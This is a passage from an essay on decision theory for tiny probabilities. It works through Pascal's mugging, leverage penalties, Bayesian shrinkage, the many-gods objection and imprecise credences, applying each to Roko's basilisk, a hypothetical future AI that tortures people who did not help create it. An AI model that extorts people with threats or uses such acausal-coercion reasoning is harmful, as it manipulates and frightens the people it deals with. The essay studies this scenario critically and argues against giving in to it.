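Very few arguments are reliable enough to support a probability of one in a trillion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the claim that the argument is sound. Then

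$$P(X) = P(X\mid A)\,P(A) + P(X\mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A).$$

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster given such a flaw, then the chance of both is 1 in 10 million, whatever the argument concludes.

| Probability according to the argument | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 910,000 |
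| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 9.9 million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0 | 1 in 10 million |

Someone who has estimated a probability of one in a billion therefore gains almost nothing by adding conditions until the estimate falls to one in a trillion.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts also make mistakes when a great deal is at stake. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

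When an argument puts the probability of disaster at one in a trillion, uncertainty about the argument tends to raise the estimate, because nearly any alternative will be higher. Uncertainty could just as easily lower an estimate of 40% as raise it.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes an extreme case. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind such a number is flawed, the overall probability can be that low only if the risk is below $10^{-37}$ even when the reasoning is flawed, which seems hard to justify.

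The analysis Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings is more persuasive because it relies on several arguments. Black holes of this kind should evaporate almost immediately. If they don't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If both arguments fail, any black hole that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

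Independent arguments can lower the chance of error much further than one long argument can. Someone might argue that a future AI would have no reason to punish people, and separately that it could not recreate them. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. In practice, a mistaken view of what superintelligence is like could undermine both at once.

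The hardest quantity to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. One of their examples shows why. A safety analysis for an American collider concluded from the survival of the Earth and other bodies that high-energy collisions were harmless. It did not account for the fact that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower than the original.

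Similarly, a mistake in someone's case against the basilisk would not make the basilisk likely, because most of the six conditions could still fail. A 1 in 10,000 chance of punishment might therefore be far too high, but choosing a better figure would bring back the original problem of estimating the probability of a scenario nobody has observed.

The allowance for error also leaves people open to Pascal's mugging. If it stays at 1 in 10 million however large the threat, a threat of a trillion units carries an expected loss of 100,000 units, and larger threats carry more. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, replies that human fallibility cannot justify a minimum credence for every claim, because the credences would add up to more than 1. If a person gave a credence of 1 in 10 million to each of 100 million mutually exclusive threats, the total would be 10. People can reasonably worry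 about being overconfident, but they need a reason to apply that worry to one scenario and not to its many rivals.

### Priors that fall as the stakes rise

A probability estimate with no fixed minimum can fall as the threat grows. The economist Robin Hanson suggested why it should in his response to Yudkowsky's original post about Pascal's mugging. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of an enormous number of others, so someone told they are in that position should start out very sceptical, and more sceptical the more people are supposedly at stake.

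Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Suppose that at most ten people can share responsibility for deciding someone's fate, and that this can happen at most ten times in that person's life. A randomly chosen person then has at most a $100/N$ chance of being responsible for the fate of $N$ people. The expected number of people they could save or doom is at most

$$\frac{100}{N}\times N = 100,$$

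whether $N$ is a million or $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$. The mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

The penalty is not enough by itself, because there are infinitely many possible values of $N$. If each of them added 100 to the expected number of victims, the total would be infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with a penalty for complexity. If each hypothesis $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ that depends on how complicated it is, and the weights add up to no more than 1, then

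$$\sum_i w_i\,\frac{100}{N_i}\,N_i = 100\sum_i w_i \leq 100.$$

For threats of moderate size, the complexity penalty may be enough. Yudkowsky says he would readily assign a probability below $10^{-18}$ to a random stranger having magic powers, which is low enough to defeat Bostrom's version of the mugging. The penalty is much less effective against threats involving numbers like a googolplex, which is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros but takes only a few words to describe, and so incurs only a small penalty.

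#### Evidence that cannot persuade

Yudkowsky borrows "muggle", the Harry Potter novels' word for people without magic, to describe someone whose prior is so low that no evidence can change their mind. In one of his scenarios, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, then tears open the sky to prove that he has the power to do it. Someone with a prior of one in a googolplex would need more than $10^{100}$ bits of evidence, each doubling the odds, to take the offer seriously. No human brain could take in that much evidence, so even a hallucination would be a far more probable explanation to them than an honest offer.

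The leverage penalty makes a hypothesis less probable the more people it would let someone affect. Applied strictly, it could require rejecting a scientific theory that fits the evidence. Yudkowsky imagines a physicist who discovers simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy but also imply that humanity's descendants could create a googolplex people. The penalty would require rejecting the equations because they would put people alive today in a position to affect too many others.

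*Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* raises a similar objection with much smaller numbers. If the chance of affecting $N$ people is about $1/N$, humanity should start out thinking that its chance of doing anything about global warming is at most one in hundreds of billions, because so many future people would benefit.

That objection is easier to answer, because about 40 bits of evidence are enough to raise a prior of one in a trillion to even odds. Yudkowsky gives a larger example. If the reachable universe could support $10^{80}$ centuries of life, the hundred billion humans who have lived so far would have a prior of roughly $10^{-68}$ of being in a position to decide its future. He argues that 226 bits of evidence can overcome this, and that people get far more than that by looking around a room and seeing that they are on Earth. However, seeing the room only shows that they live early in history,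 and they would see the same room if humanity had no great future.

Yudkowsky offers a partial reply for the case of a googolplex lives. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if the mugger is lying. A credence of $1/N$ in the mugger's claim, where $N$ is the number of lives at stake, then rises to about $10^9/N$, so paying saves an expected billion lives. The person should therefore pay, and their decision depends only on the strength of the evidence. But they would still be almost certain that the mugger was lying, much like someone who starts with an infinitely small credence in the basilisk.

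Yudkowsky finds this "a bit suspicious". He says that if he really saw the sky open, he would conclude that his prior had been wrong and start again. This violates Bayes' rule, but it may be sensible for people who can't work out all the consequences of their beliefs. It also gives him an answer to a mugger who only asks him to imagine the evidence, since imagining a hole in the sky gives him no reason to revise his prior.

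#### Reasoning backwards from the decision

Another objection is that the penalty looks like wishful thinking. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends priors that fall in proportion to the stakes, but admits that the argument seems backwards. People normally form beliefs about the world and then decide what to do, whereas here they change their beliefs to avoid a decision they dislike.

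The post replies that everyone already does something similar. Learning from experience requires assuming that simpler explanations are more likely, and nobody can prove that assumption without relying on experience. A commenter points out that a person could also learn from experience if they favoured simple explanations in every case except one, where they favoured some elaborate theory they happened to like, so usefulness for learning does not by itself single out the right prior.

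Hanson's argument is stronger here because it gives a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend on the mugging scenario. It is impossible for most people to each control the fate of most others. The argument still relies on treating oneself as a random member of a very large group, which is controversial.

#### One person, tormented for a very long time

The leverage penalty was a response to threats against large numbers of people, but the basilisk threatens the person reading about it. Being responsible for one's own future is not unusual. If $N$ counts people, $N$ is 1 and the penalty disappears, even if the punishment lasts a googolplex years.

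A defender could count moments instead. If a person's existence consists of a short ordinary life followed by $L$ days of torture, almost all of their days are spent in torture. A randomly chosen day has only about a $1/L$ chance of being any particular earlier day on which they could still prevent the torture. On this view, the credence in a punishment should be inversely proportional to its length. If a person also multiplies by 1 in a million for the six conditions, their expected loss is a millionth of a unit at every value of $L$, and they should keep their money.

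This version of the leverage penalty has to allow people to plan for old age. A 20-year-old deciding whether to smoke may affect 20,000 later days, and it would be absurd to tell them that they probably won't live that long. Records of other people's lives provide enough evidence to overcome the penalty, because they show that 20-year-olds usually live for decades. There are no such records of people whom an AI has recreated and tortured, so the penalty would remain for that scenario. But this version also assumes that people should treat the present day as a random draw from all the days they will ever experience, which is far from obvious. Without that assumption, the leverage penalty doesn't lower the probability of a scenario in which all the harm falls on one person.

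### Shrinking rough estimates

Another approach is to judge how much weight a rough estimate of a threat's size deserves, without changing the size itself. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of that charity evaluator, starts with online reviews. A restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three perfect reviews then scores 3.97, while one with a hundred perfect reviews scores 4.88.

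Karnofsky applies the same idea to the value of an action. Suppose the prior for that value is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Someone then estimates the value as $X$, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is $s$. Bayes' rule gives the adjusted value

$$\frac{\mu/\sigma^2 + X/s^2}{1/\sigma^2 + 1/s^2}.$$

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, weighted toward the less uncertain of the two. If $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, it simplifies to $X/(1+s^2)$.

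When the error stays the same, a larger estimate still gives a larger adjusted value. But someone who makes a wild guess about an enormous benefit is likely to be wrong by an enormous amount. If the error is as large as the estimate itself, the adjusted value is

$$\frac{X}{X^2+1},$$

which falls once $X$ is greater than 1.

| Estimate $X$ | Adjusted value if the error is 1 | Adjusted value if the error is $X$ |
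|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 0.000001 |

On this model, a mugger who threatens more people becomes less persuasive. Karnofsky contrasts this with the common practice of assuming that a rough estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless. Under that assumption, an estimate of $X$ still has an expected value of $0.0001X$, which grows without limit as $X$ increases.

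This works only if the error grows quickly with the estimate. If the error grows only as the square root of the estimate $X$, the adjusted value is $X/(1+X)$, which rises towards 1 as $X$ increases, so a larger threat is always slightly more persuasive than a smaller one.

The more important assumption is that the prior has thin tails. A normal distribution treats extreme values as almost impossible before anyone has made an estimate. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, notes that a normal distribution's density ten standard deviations from the centre is only about $10^{-22}$ of its density at the centre, so a rough estimate fails to overcome such a prior. The reply also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccinations in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones. A normal prior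 would have made so large a difference extremely unlikely.

The result changes with a heavier tail. A Cauchy distribution looks something like a normal distribution, but its tail probability falls only in proportion to $1/X$. With a Cauchy prior and an error as large as the estimate, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 for very large estimates instead of falling to zero. With a still heavier tail, it grows without limit. Karnofsky recognised this dependence and wrote that the crucial question was whether the prior probability of an effect of at least $X$ falls faster than $X$ rises. He thought it would for any reasonable prior.

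Even a prior that passes may have little effect. In an example from the reply, a charity can save at least 10 lives with a million dollars, and the probability that it can save more than $X$ is $(10/X)^{1.5}$. One charity in a thousand then saves more than 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves more than 100,000. The second group is a thousand times rarer but saves a hundred times as many lives, so evidence favoring it by a factor of only ten makes up the difference.

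Karnofsky says the prior should come from life experience, and that even the few actions a person has taken provide some evidence. This is reasonable for charities but less convincing for a future AI, because nothing in ordinary life would reveal whether such a machine could exist. But people have experience of frightening stories that nobody can check, including many predictions of the end of the world. Nearly all of those with a deadline have turned out to be false. That is a good reason to start with a low credence in the basilisk, but it doesn't determine whether the credence should be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

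Readers may also discount the same estimate twice. Roko's figure of 1 in 500 may already reflect his doubts about such stories. If it does, a reader who lowers it further because of those same doubts will end up with a probability that is too low.

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) applies a similar correction to the probability itself. In his dialogue, Pascal meets two kinds of mugger equally often. One kind has a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest and the other $10^{-20}$, but Pascal can't tell them apart and guesses at random which kind he has met. Each mugger asks for his wallet, which is worth one happy day, and offers enough days in return to make the deal look worth 1.5 happy days.

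If Pascal guesses that the mugger has a $10^{-16}$ chance of being honest, the mugger offers him $1.5\times10^{16}$ days. The average mugger's chance of being honest is about $5\times10^{-17}$, so the offer is worth only 0.75 days and Pascal should refuse. But if he guesses $10^{-20}$, the mugger has to offer $1.5\times10^{20}$ days, which are worth more than 7,500. Pascal should therefore pay only the mugger who seems less honest.

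Someone who tends to overestimate small probabilities should discount them more heavily. But Russell notes that the discount is always finite, so some offers will still be large enough to accept.

### How people react to small probabilities

All these methods assume that people can respond sensibly to differences between very small numbers. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) by asking students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. Other students, asked instead about losing $20, gave median answers of $1 and $18.

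The students who imagined losing money were quite sensitive to the probability. Those who imagined the shock were willing to pay only 43% more to avoid a risk 99 times as large. The scenarios were hypothetical, and none had a probability as low as one in a million. Still, the results suggest that a vivid threat can feel almost as bad when it is improbable as when it is nearly certain. If so, someone frightened by the basilisk should not use the strength of that fear to estimate $q$.

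The 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community measured anxiety about Roko's basilisk, but not how likely respondents thought the punishment was. *Roko's basilisk* reports that 8.8% of the self-selected respondents had felt anxious about it, another 11.8% had too but attributed this to a general habit of worrying, and 79.4% had not. RationalWiki describes people who became very distressed about the basilisk while being fairly sure that it was a silly idea, so anxiety and a high credence don't always go together.

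### Tiny probabilities and uncertain ones

A probability can be very uncertain without being small. Someone who thinks the chance of a disaster is somewhere between 2% and 40% has no precise estimate, but every number in that range would justify serious precautions. People sometimes overlook this when they call concern about AI in general a Pascal's wager on the grounds that the possible harm is very large and its probability is hard to estimate.

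Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, personally estimates the probability of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Hubinger also judged current models to be low-risk. Other people think 10% is far too high, but they are disputing an ordinary probability rather than a tiny one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the mugging objection irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people actually claim are "very far from tiny". It adds that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgments, since doing nothing is also a choice.

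Yudkowsky complains that people use the term "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, even when the probability isn't low. But the critics' argument is stronger than this suggests, because one donor's chance of preventing extinction is small even if the chance of extinction is 10%. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on a similarly small chance that one person's choice will matter.

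Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 8 lives on average, so it can look worthwhile even without counting future generations. A million such donations would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal’s Mugging* page compares this to voting, where each person has a tiny chance of changing the result but a large group can easily decide it. By contrast, a million people who paid Bostrom's mugger would almost certainly achieve nothing.

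Suppose the donation lowers the risk by only one in $10^{20}$. In expectation, it saves less than a billionth of a life among people alive today, so its expected value is negligible unless the future contains an astronomical number of people. The comparison with Pascal's mugging is then fair, however likely extinction is. The critics' objection therefore applies to only some arguments for working on AI risk, and whether it applies depends much more on how much the donor can change the risk than on whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

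It is hard to draw a fixed line between tiny probabilities and ordinary ones. Leben (2020) suggests in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* that a risk must pass a "plausibility threshold" before people take it into account. He places the risk from AI above the threshold and suggests that the fear of a black hole at the Large Hadron Collider may fall below it, but he gives no number. Whether a risk passed a numerical threshold would also depend on how people described it. A 1% chance of disaster over a century is only about 1 in 5 billion per minute, and a rule that ignored each minute's risk would ignore the whole century's. Whether people should ever disregard small probabilities on principle is a separate question about decision rules.

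The basilisk could fall above or below such a cutoff. Roko's 1 in 500 is an ordinary probability, while the 1 in a million from the six conditions is small enough for most people to ignore in daily life. Hubinger's estimate doesn't show which is closer, because it concerns an AI that kills everyone rather than one that singles out the people who failed to help it. Someone who mistakenly used 10% as $q$ would contribute to avoid any punishment worse than 9 units.

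## Opposed scenarios and whether they cancel

All the estimates of $q$ so far leave out the chance that a future AI will punish the people who helped to create it. If this risk is as large as the risk of punishment for not helping, the enormous losses cancel, leaving only what a person gives up by contributing. But losses this large cancel only if the two risks match very closely.

### Gods who punish belief

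This reply comes from the debate about Pascal's wager, where philosophers call it the many-gods objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that most people consider it the most important objection to Pascal's table of payoffs. The table includes only one god, who rewards belief, but other gods might want something else. Denis Diderot remarked in the eighteenth century that an imam could reason just as Pascal did. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* adds that many branches of Christianity expect members of the others to go to hell, and that there could be a "God of Atheism" who stays hidden on purpose.

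These gods seriously weaken the wager under plain infinite arithmetic. Two religions that each promise an infinite reward have the same expected value, even if one is much more probable, and any chance of a god who sends believers to an infinitely bad hell makes the expected value of belief undefined. The objection is weaker against the repaired versions of the wager, on which people should follow the god they find most probable and rival gods cancel only if their probabilities are exactly equal.

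Some defenders of Pascal's wager reply that people may leave bizarre or unappealing religions out of the decision table. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that the existing justifications for this are unsatisfying, but that some people are blameless, or even praiseworthy, for ignoring every religion but one. Jewish, Christian and Muslim versions of Pascal would then each wager on a different god. But a person can be blameless for ignoring a religion that is quite likely to be true, so this argument excuses the person who wagers but does not fix the expected-value calculation.

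According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky pointed out in the original 2010 discussion that an opposing AI was just as reasonable to postulate as Roko's. The article also reports that Roko compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager on Twitter in 2020 and argued that the many-gods refutation applies to both. This objection differs from saying that the basilisk is too improbable to matter, because even at Roko's own figure of 1 in 500, the expected losses would cancel if there were also a 1 in 500 chance of an equally harsh punishment for helping.

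Fiction has several candidates for the opposing AI. RationalWiki mentions AM, the computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", which blames humanity for its tortured existence and torments the last five survivors. In a short story by Roth (2022) in *Roko’s Wager*, the basilisk takes revenge on the people who aided it, for "bringing it into this world of boredom and pain". An opposing AI could instead be a competitor that punishes people for having helped a different AI.

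### A column for the opposed AI

The matrix needs one more column to include these scenarios. Let $p_1$ be the credence that someone builds an AI that punishes those who knew and did not help, and $p_2$ the credence that someone builds one that punishes those who helped. Either punishment is a loss of $L$, and contributing lowers the payoff by $c$. As before, $r$ is the credence that someone builds a superintelligent AI of any kind.

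| | No AI | AI punishes nobody | AI punishes those who did not help | AI punishes those who helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | $1-r$ | $r-p_1-p_2$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ |
| Aware, does not contribute | 0 | 1 | $-L$ | 1 |
| Aware, contributes | $-c$ | $1-c$ | $1-c$ | $-L-c$ |

The expected values are:

$$EV(\text{abstain}) = r - p_1(1+L)$$

$$EV(\text{contribute}) = r - c - p_2(1+L)$$

Contributing is therefore better only when

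$$p_1 - p_2 > \frac{c}{1+L},$$

and for a large loss the right-hand side is practically $c/L$. The opposed scenarios cancel the threat, in the sense that keeping the money is better, whenever $p_1 - p_2$ is smaller than that. This includes every case in which $p_2$ is the larger of the two.

Suppose $p_1$ is one in a billion, $p_2$ is 0.9 in a billion, $L$ is $10^{15}$ and $c$ is 1. The expected loss from punishment is 1,000,000 for abstaining and 900,000 for contributing. The opposed scenario therefore offsets nine tenths of the expected benefit of contributing, but the remaining 100,000 is still far more than the cost of 1.

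| Credence in the opposed AI, $p_2$ | Net advantage of contributing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 0.9 in a billion | 99,999 |
| 0.999999 in a billion | 0 |
| 1 in a billion | −1 |
| 1.1 in a billion | −100,001 |

The threat cancels here only if $p_2$ falls short of $p_1$ by at most one part in a million. If $L$ were $10^{18}$, the permitted shortfall would be one part in a billion. If $L$ were only $10^9$, $p_2$ could be 0 and contributing would still be no better than abstaining. Opposed scenarios are thus a very robust reply to moderate threats, which people could mostly ignore anyway, but a tiny difference between the two probabilities is enough to defeat the reply when the threat is enormous.

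The two punishments may also differ in size. Suppose the basilisk threatens a loss of $L_1$ and the opposed AI threatens a loss of $L_2$. When these losses are large, contributing is better if, roughly, $p_1L_1 - p_2L_2 > c$. An AI like AM might be a tenth as likely as the basilisk but punish people a hundred times as harshly, and contributing would then be the more dangerous choice.

Besides AIs that treat everybody equally badly, many other imaginable AIs make no difference to the choice. RationalWiki quotes LessWrong commenter Mitchell Porter's example of Egbert, an AI that will torture puppies unless a man in New York buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. Egbert gives the man a reason to buy the books but no reason to help or not help the basilisk, unless he can't afford both. Only AIs that treat helpers worse than non-helpers can cancel the basilisk, and their probabilities have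 to add up to nearly $p_1$, so the fact that there are countless possible AIs with countless demands is not enough. If each of the cancelling AIs had a probability of one in a trillion, it would take about a thousand to offset a basilisk with a probability of one in a billion.

### Many muggers

Yudkowsky doubted that opposed scenarios could settle Pascal's mugging, because huge finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match. Hiller and Hasan (2023) argue that the probabilities can match. Their paper, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continues Bostrom's dialogue between Pascal and the mugger.

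Their Pascal first tries to protect himself by choosing his credences carefully. He refuses to give one credence to every promise the mugger might make. Instead, he says that his credence in a promise of $x$ days of bliss is

$$\frac{1}{10^6\,(x+1{,}000)}.$$

At these odds, no promise is worth as much as a millionth of a day. The mugger responds by introducing his Boss, who says that whenever he is going to promise $x$ days, $2^x$ of his associates silently promise the same. If Pascal thinks the chance of a promise of $x$ days is $1/2^x$, the number of associates exactly offsets it, and the expected value of paying becomes

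$$\sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{2^x}\cdot 2^x\cdot\frac{x}{10^6\,(x+1{,}000)} = \infty.$$

Pascal finds the Boss's story absurd and gives it a probability of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but dividing an infinite sum by 1,000 quadrillion leaves it infinite. He could choose a credence that falls exponentially as the promises grow, which would make the sum finite. But his only reason for choosing it would be to avoid paying, and the Boss could always tell a bigger story. He could refuse to state any probabilities, but then he would need to explain why he states them for anything else.

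A stranger then asks what might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. One of the other figures in the alley might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has already insisted that Pascal should not assign zero probability to anything possible.

Hiller and Hasan explain the mugger's success in terms of salience. They call a possibility salient once a person has included it in the calculation, whether individually or as part of a long series. The mugger makes remote rewards for paying salient but leaves out remote rewards for refusing. Under their rule, a person may discount a newly salient possibility after discovering an omitted one with the same probability and payoff for the opposite choice. To discount a whole series, the person needs a second series that matches it one to one.

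The probability of a particular strange event can still depend on what Pascal does. His wallet is more likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he hands it over than if he keeps it. But if he keeps it, it might fly into his own sink, and he has no reason to think that less likely than the first flight. For such different events to cancel, their total expected value must be the same whether he hands over the wallet or keeps it. The stranger concedes that if the totals were unequal, Pascal might have to accept the offer.

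Small probabilities still count in full when no opposite scenario cancels them. Pascal should not ignore the slight chance that driving his car will make the climate worse, because driving is more likely to do harm than good. He should also step back from the mugger, even though being knocked out at any particular quadrillionth of a second is extremely improbable. Stepping back makes a blow less likely at each of those moments, and no opposing effect offsets this. Hiller and Hasan think that at least some of the remote effects on humanity's future that Balfour's mugger relied on are symmetrical, but they allow that others may not be.

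They conclude that classical decision theory needs no amendment. Pascal adds the terms that the mugger left out, and they cancel when he compares the two options, so he doesn't round any probability down to zero. This works well if the totals are finite. If remote rewards are worth $T$ whatever he does, then paying is worth $T - 1$ and refusing is worth $T$. In the Boss's version, though, $T$ is infinite, so both options have the same expected value and the theory gives him no reason to keep his wallet. Pascal needs the further principle that he may strike out identical gambles before comparing what is left. This principle is very plausible, and something like it would also help with Wilkinson's problem of choosing between breakfast cereals, but it goes beyond comparing expected values.

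The argument also needs Pascal to treat the mugger's promise as no evidence that he will deliver. Hiller and Hasan defend this with Bayes' rule, arguing that someone with the power to hand out quadrillions of happy days would be unlikely to ask for a wallet. If such a being is a hundred times less likely than an ordinary swindler to make the request, hearing it should lower Pascal's credence in the magic powers from $10^{-16}$ to about $10^{-18}$. The mugger's promise would then be less likely than some of its rivals, so they would no longer cancel exactly, but the difference would favour keeping the wallet.

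The basilisk is harder to dismiss in this way because no AI has made the threat, so there is no suspicious request to explain. The case for it rests on reasoning about what a future AI would want, and that reasoning might favour one scenario over its opposite.

### Is the basilisk likelier than its opposite?

In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (23 May 2023), Raemon wrote that about once a month LessWrong's moderators get a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something similar. Acausal extortion refers to threats between parties who cannot communicate and must predict each other instead. In a later thread, the user Horosphere asked for a single clear reason not to worry about such threats, one more persuasive than the usual reasons for not paying Pascal's mugger. The answers did not satisfy Horosphere, who wrote a longer defence of the threat a few months later.

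Several people in the thread replied with opposed scenarios. One imagined two AIs that hate each other, so that AI B tortures anyone who helped AI A. Horosphere answered that the two sides are not equally likely. People expect someone to build a superintelligent AI, and almost any such AI would prefer to exist, since it can't achieve its goals otherwise. An AI that rewards help therefore has an understandable motive, while a god who punishes belief just reverses the original idea. There is also no reason to expect every AI to have a counterpart with precisely the opposite goal. The opposite of filling the universe with spherical planets made of water, for example, would be much more complicated to specify.

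Horosphere also called the simple basilisk more of a Schelling point than its rivals. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on without communicating because it stands out. For example, two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Far more people have heard of the basilisk than of any particular AI that punishes its followers.

The commenter who had suggested the two AIs replied that nobody has any idea what would stand out to a superintelligence, and that the basilisk's fame among humans would hardly affect which AI they build. Horosphere accepted the point about which AI gets built, but thought the basilisk's fame could still affect how that AI chose to behave. In response to the point about ignorance, Horosphere argued that people can't predict a strong chess program's moves, yet can be fairly sure that it would sooner lose a pawn than a queen.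 The other commenter thought this comparison unfair because people understand the rules of chess and have watched millions of games.

A similar disagreement appears in *Many gods refutation and instrumental goals proper one*, another LessWrong discussion. One participant raised the many-gods objection to acausal blackmail, and another replied that "AI isn't pulled randomly out of mindspace" (the range of all possible minds). People will build AIs for particular purposes, so the objection has to be about the AIs they are likely to build. This is right, but it doesn't obviously support the basilisk argument, because developers have no more reason to build an AI that tortures people for not helping than one that tortures people for helping.

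The preference for existing is the best reason anyone in these exchanges gives for thinking $p_1$ larger than $p_2$. It makes AM a less likely threat than the basilisk, but it is a much weaker point against other opposed AIs. A competitor that lost ground because people funded its rival would have the same kind of motive as the basilisk. So would an AI with broadly human values that wanted to discourage people from giving in to cruel threats. Governments similarly prosecuted wartime collaborators after 1945, including some who pleaded that they had acted out of fear. Anyone who believes a future AI could influence people today by planning to punish them should accept that several AIs could do so, and that some would want people not to contribute.

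Estimates in the thread differed widely. Horosphere thought that responding to the basilisk would almost certainly change the probability of something significant by more than 1 in 1,000. Another commenter's best guess was about 1 in 10 billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. If every day of torture is equally bad and contributing is as bad as one day of it, contributing is justified above about three years of threatened torture on the first estimate and about 27 million years on the second. A threat of a billion years exceeds both. For a threat that large, whether the difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ is positive or negative matters more than its size, and neither side had much evidence about which it was.

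### Ignorance and equal credences

One response applies the principle of indifference, which says that people with no reason to favour either scenario should give both the same credence. The threats would then cancel exactly. Pascal seems to have used the same principle when he treated God's existence as an even chance because reason could not settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether complete ignorance justifies equal probabilities. For example, a lottery ticket either wins or loses, but that doesn't make its chance of winning one half.

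The lottery player at least knows how many tickets there are. In the basilisk's case, the answer depends on how a person divides up the possibilities. Suppose someone gives a total credence of 2 in a billion to AIs that punish people over whether they helped, with $L$ still at $10^{15}$ and $c$ at 1:

| How the person lists the possibilities | $p_1$ (in billionths) | $p_2$ (in billionths) | Net advantage of contributing |
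|---|---|---|---|
| Punishes non-helpers; punishes helpers | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Punishes non-helpers; resents being built; punishes a rival's helpers | 0.67 | 1.33 | about −667,000 |
| Well-meaning and punishes non-helpers; selfish and punishes non-helpers; punishes helpers | 1.33 | 0.67 | about +667,000 |

Each list treats its entries as equally likely, and no list is obviously correct. A person applying the principle of indifference could therefore reach any of the three answers, including that they should give away their income.

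Having no evidence also differs from having evidence that balances. The encyclopedia mentions Thomas Morris's suggestion that Pascal was addressing someone with equally strong evidence for and against God. A coin that has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses gives strong grounds for a credence of about one half. A magician's coin, which may have two heads, two tails or any bias at all, gives no such grounds, even if one half is the only number that doesn't seem arbitrary. The opposed AIs are much more like the magician's coin. Even 10,000 tosses would establish the probability only to within about a percentage point, while the basilisk calculation may need the opposed probabilities to match to one part in a million.

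Being very unsure which of the two scenarios is likelier doesn't make them cancel either, as long as the person still has definite credences. Suppose that, on little more than a hunch, they are 60% confident that $p_1$ exceeds $p_2$ by one in 10 billion, and 40% confident that it falls short by the same amount. The average difference is 2 in 100 billion, which, multiplied by $10^{15}$, gives contributing an expected advantage of 20,000 units.

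### What imprecise credences permit

Alternatively, one could say that the evidence supports only a range of credences. Suppose a person thinks $p_1$ and $p_2$ could each reasonably be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 in a billion, in any combination. The net advantage of contributing then ranges from about −1,000,000 to +1,000,000, and neither option is better across the whole range.

A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one reasonable pair of credences, so this person may keep their money or give it all away. Imprecision therefore supports a weaker conclusion than exact cancelling, which would make contributing a mistake. Someone who ignores the basilisk can conclude that they aren't being irrational, but they can tell a friend who obeys it only that obeying isn't required.

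Overlapping ranges do not guarantee even this much freedom. A person might have no idea whether $p_1$ is nearer 0.5 or 1.5 in a billion and still be sure that $p_2$ is a tenth lower than $p_1$. The two ranges would overlap almost completely, but contributing would be better on every pair of credences the person considers reasonable. Horosphere's argument about existence is meant to establish a fixed relation of this kind. A critic can resist it by showing that it is reasonable to think the opposed scenarios, taken together, may be at least as likely as the original, without showing that the two sides are equally likely. That is a fairly modest claim, because the opposed scenarios include AIs that would punish people for giving in.

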